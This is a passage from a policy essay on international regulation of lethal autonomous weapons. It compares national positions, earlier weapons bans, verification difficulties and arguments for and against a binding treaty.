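Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, in Australia to fly alongside crewed ones. In a December 2025 test, it shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The shot was under human control in the ordinary sense, because the crew of a command aircraft had authorized it.

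Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, is a harder case because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so people ashore may be unable to supervise it while it is submerged. In September 2025 the Australian government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet for surveillance and strike missions. If Australia ever lets one attack by itself, people will have to exercise almost all their control through its design, its testing and the orders they give it before it dives.

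Australia's position on a binding instrument is the least clear of the four. SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), a primer by an Australian member of Stop Killer Robots, says the government insists that new international law is not required. The following month, Australia delivered the joint statement in favour of the CCW that the UK had helped to lead. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists France and Germany among the 21 countries behind the statement, and both said that September that they were ready to negotiate. A country can therefore prefer the CCW and still want a treaty.

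Australia did not speak when the preparatory meeting debated the next mandate in September 2026. It is unclear from its statements whether it has joined the 76 states that are ready to negotiate.

Australia's earlier reasons for waiting mostly no longer apply. In the statement calling a ban premature, Australia said states had no agreed definition and noted doubts about whether such weapons existed or were viable. The parties now have an agreed characterization, which Australia accepted, and an autonomous drone has reportedly killed civilians in Ukraine.

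### What might move each of them

The four governments would need different things from the talks that run to 2028. Israel objects to making control a legal rule at all, so better drafting is unlikely to change its position. India has already accepted prohibitions in principle, and bargaining with it would concern scope and who checks compliance. A text that met all of India's conditions might cover very little. It would exclude Harpy because it attacks radars, and the SGR-A1 because it was used with a human operator.

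South Korea's consent depends more on the United States, Russia and China than on a treaty's wording. Australia looks the easiest to persuade. Like South Korea, it is a party to Additional Protocol I and must already review new weapons before using them. A treaty that required testing, legal reviews and trained operators would mostly commit Australia to what it says it already does.

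## Do earlier weapons bans fit software?

Sceptics often argue that autonomous weapons are too unlike the weapons that governments have banned before. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earlier bans covered things that people could identify and that had little military value.
2. Autonomy is a dual-use software function, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and engineers can add it to ordinary weapons.
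3. So the earlier bans are a poor model for autonomous weapons.

None of the five governments appears to have made the whole argument, though India has come closest. In its 2025 paper, India wanted regulations to cover a weapon's use and effects, "and not … the constituent technology". In an undated statement, India objected to stigmatising these technologies and linked that objection to their civilian benefits, above all in reducing poverty. India also recognised early that armies can add autonomy gradually. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), a campaigner's account of that year's talks, quotes India's worry about "the creeping nature of technology with existing weapons systems".

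The Republic of Korea (2025) has also called AI dual-use, but it treated this as a source of risk rather than a reason to avoid a treaty. The UK and Israel have made the argument about military value. The UK feared that a ban might cover weapons whose autonomous functions were switched off, and Israel told the UN in 2024 that these weapons may serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". Australia doesn't seem to have used the dual-use argument, although it did not support negotiating a binding instrument in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024).

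Scholars have drawn the comparison with earlier bans. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that civilian AI is so widespread that outsiders would struggle to monitor its development and check compliance.

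### Lasers and chemicals

The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone.

Lasers were as dual-use as software is, and governments had the same worries about restricting them. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, describes how Japan wanted to protect lasers used for guidance and measurement, while the United States wanted to protect those used for targeting and range-finding. Sweden, which wanted the ban, promised that it did not intend to deny anyone laser technology. The protocol did not cause the problems governments had feared. Armies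 kept their laser-guided weapons, and surgeons went on to use lasers routinely to correct eyesight. India supported the protocol, which meets the condition India now sets for autonomous weapons because it does not restrict the constituent technology.

The laser ban doesn't refute the point about military value. Blinding lasers had some value, since the United States had invested in them and the ICRC warned that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. But Human Rights Watch concedes that they would not have transformed war, whereas autonomous weapons might, and it concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is more urgent. That potential is a good reason to want a ban, but it also makes one harder to agree, because governments give up a weapon more easily when they can manage without it.

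Chemical weapons are a harder test because armies had used them on a huge scale and stockpiled them for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines them by purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under its "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention therefore allows a waterworks to hold chlorine but bans putting it in a bomb. The criterion also covers newly invented poisons.

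The convention also requires companies to report, through their governments, the chemicals they make and use above certain thresholds, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check chemical plants. The UK, India, South Korea and Australia have accepted this system, while Israel signed the convention but never ratified it. India declared a stockpile and destroyed it. South Korea reportedly did the same but has never acknowledged it publicly.

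Governments also control dual-use goods through export lists. According to IDSA, the list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that India joined in 2017, covers autonomous submersibles and explicitly mentions autonomy in flight-control systems. So officials can write rules for technology with civilian uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons could use the laser protocol's test, which is what a weapon's designers meant it to do, or the chemical convention's test, which is what its owners intend to use it for.

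### What an inspector could check

The better objection is that a ban on software would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can take samples from a chemical plant's tanks, pipes and waste, and its owners can't convert it overnight without leaving traces. But an army could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then install software that doesn't as soon as they left.

According to Wareham, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the 2015 meeting that it should be possible to tell from a weapon's software or hardware whether it allows meaningful human control. He may be right about the copy that inspectors examine, and they could record a digital fingerprint of approved software to compare with what they find later. But they would need access to drones in the field, and few armies would let foreigners read the code that guides their weapons, because that knowledge would help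 an enemy defeat them.

Take a small attack drone with a camera, a warhead, a radio link and software that recognises vehicles. Its users can choose between three settings:

- **(a) Approval.** The drone finds a vehicle, sends a picture to its operator and attacks only if the operator agrees.
- **(b) Pursuit.** The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it even if jamming cuts the radio link.
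- **(c) Search.** The operator sets an area and a target profile, and the drone attacks whatever matches the profile.

The drone looks the same from the outside in all three settings. The code may be nearly the same too, because the software that picks out a vehicle for the operator in setting (a) can also pick one out for attack in setting (c). The main difference is whether the program waits for the operator to respond. An inspector who had the code could probably tell that setting (c) existed, but not whether a unit would later use it.

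Other evidence would be more useful. The lack of a radio link can show that a drone attacks without waiting for approval, if the drone has to find its own target. Contracts, training manuals and test records show what an army plans to do. After an attack, the drone's log could show whether a person or the software chose the target, if the army kept the log and handed it over.

The characterization adopted in September 2026 depends on what a system can do, so if setting (c) is installed, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon even while its operator uses setting (a). The British government feared this in 2024. But under a two-tier treaty, a weapon can count as autonomous and remain lawful.

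The ICRC would ban a different set of autonomous weapons than the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would. It wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require supervision by a person who can step in.

| How the drone is used | December 2025 draft | ICRC's proposals |
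|---|---|---|
| (a) A person approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed |
| (b) It follows a vehicle that a person chose | Allowed | Allowed |
| (c) It hunts tanks for 20 minutes in a small area without civilians | Allowed, within limits | Allowed, if a person supervises |
| (c) It hunts people | Prohibited only if nobody can use it lawfully | Prohibited |
| (c) It hunts anything like a military truck, across a city, for a day | Almost certainly prohibited | Prohibited |

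Existing law applies in every row. An operator who approves a strike on an ambulance in setting (a) commits the same wrong as one who bombs it from an aircraft. In setting (b), a strike can also go wrong if smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks on to the one behind it. India wants to exclude uncrewed vehicles altogether, so under its proposal the new rules would, oddly, not cover this drone in any setting.

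The last three rows all use setting (c) but differ in target, place and time. No inspector could determine those in advance by examining the drone. A treaty would therefore have to work mainly through orders, training and investigations after the fact, as most humanitarian law does. The laser protocol has no inspectors either. Even the chemical convention relies partly on investigation. Syria joined in 2013 but hid part of its stockpile, and international investigators later established that its forces had kept using chlorine and sarin.

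Without inspections, though, a government can't be sure that its rivals are complying. This wasn't a serious problem for blinding lasers, because an army lost little if an enemy cheated. But an army that gave up setting (c) might lose a great deal, particularly where jamming makes setting (a) useless. This part of the argument against using earlier bans as a model still holds, and it depends more on military value and secrecy than on dual use.

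### Missile defence

States also fear that a broad definition would cover automatic missile defences. They are right, because a ship's gun such as Phalanx can select and engage targets in its automatic mode.

Such a gun would fall into the regulated tier, and it already meets most of the limits the ICRC wants. It fires only at fast incoming objects, close to the ship and usually away from civilians, while a crew stands by to switch it off. Negotiators could say so in the treaty, which would be safer than exempting every weapon already in service. A general exemption would also cover Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Israel has exported to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service.

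Missile defence still needs some rules. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired at the aircraft and killed both airmen.

### Is existing law enough?

The UK's legal argument has hardly changed in a decade. Wareham records that at a 2015 meeting, the UK saw "no reason to believe" that humanitarian law could not deal with "an evolution in automation". Two legal experts at the meeting, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, agreed and recommended weapons reviews instead of a ban. The argument has merit, because a general rule against indiscriminate attacks still applies to new weapons.

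Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC replied that states should conduct reviews, but that the weapons raised too many issues for each state to handle alone. Governments might apply the same law inconsistently. India asked when, without an agreed definition, an upgraded weapon becomes new enough to need a review. Software makes this problem worse because an update can change how a weapon selects targets without changing anything else. The experts did not settle the question in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate said they had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

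The laser protocol is also evidence against the claim that existing law is enough. Sri Lanka (2023) argued that states would not have needed the protocol if general principles were sufficient for new weapons. In 1995, India believed that intentional blinding was already illegal and saw merit in a protocol for that reason. Human Rights Watch quotes Sweden's explanation at the time that "a general principle does not suffice" when states need a definite answer about a particular weapon.

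The ICRC made a similar complaint about the September 2026 elements. Its delegate called them a "missed opportunity" because they restate general rules without giving developers and users specific operational guidance. A commander in the tank example would want to know whether 20 minutes is acceptable, or two hours, and what to do if a refugee column might enter the area. Existing law requires the commander to take precautions but gives no figures. A treaty probably wouldn't either, but it could require every army to set a limit and justify it.

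Existing law gives less support to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Greece asked in 2015 what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if an autonomous weapon could fully comply with humanitarian law. The only principle it could think of was the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Greece doubted that this was enough. The ban is easier to defend on the moral ground that machines should not decide which people to kill than as a reading of current law. States are free to agree to such a ban, but the UK and Israel are right that existing law doesn't already impose one.

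### Is a treaty worth having without the major powers?

Singapore, which shares the aim of binding rules, made this argument most carefully in September 2026. Its delegate acknowledged that many would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but said that a premature one would not meet that standard and would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* likewise says that the CCW has an advantage over some other weapons treaties because all major military powers belong to it. South Korea's call to include all major states rests on the same idea.

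The best evidence comes from the treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Supporters negotiated both outside the CCW after talks there, which required consensus, had produced too little for them. The UK and Australia joined both treaties, but Israel, India and South Korea joined neither, nor did the United States, Russia or China.

The landmine treaty still achieved a lot. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, most of the countries that had made mines stopped, and legal trade almost ended. The cluster munitions treaty had some effect even in South Korea. The arms manufacturer Hanwha gave up its cluster munitions business in 2020 because foreign investors were avoiding the company, although another South Korean firm took over production.

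Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty restrained the governments that most wanted the weapons. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had followed the landmine treaty for years, but all five left it between December 2025 and February 2026, when they thought they might need mines. They cited the threat from Russia.

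Singapore's claim is therefore too strong, but the withdrawals make it more persuasive than it would have been in 2020. Autonomous weapons are likely to be more useful than landmines, so states will be more tempted to stay out of a treaty or leave it. But these weapons won't stay limited to a few rich armies, because cheap drones and freely available software put setting (c) within reach of dozens of states and many armed groups. A treaty that stopped most states from making or exporting the worst versions would help even if Russia ignored it.

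Supporters also have a way to begin without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. By September, more than 65 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate, although supporting a conference over US and Russian objections would be harder than declaring readiness. Opponents would probably also insist that the conference adopt any protocol by consensus.

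### Why not make the promise binding?

Canada, France, Japan and the UK each said in 2015 that they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons. Wareham observed that none of them at the time supported "the logical conclusion of a preemptive prohibition", or any new law. Treaty supporters have asked ever since what a government would lose by making human control a legal duty if it really intends to keep humans in control.

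The best answer is that a government can revise its own policy if a rival cheats by fielding weapons in setting (c) and jamming the links that setting (a) needs. Under a treaty, its lawyers, parliament and allies would hold it to the text, while a less scrupulous enemy could change a setting without inspectors seeing it. Withdrawing from the CCW or one of its protocols takes a year, and South Korea might not get a year's warning of a war. A state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting stops.

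This is a good reason to refuse a ban on every use of setting (c). Most treaty supporters, though, want only minimum rules, and it is a much weaker reason to refuse those. The UK says it would never field a weapon without trained users, proper testing and an accountable commander, and it does not make this conditional on Russian behaviour. A treaty duty to do those things would restrict the UK little in a war, because it would forbid only what the UK's stated policy already rules out.
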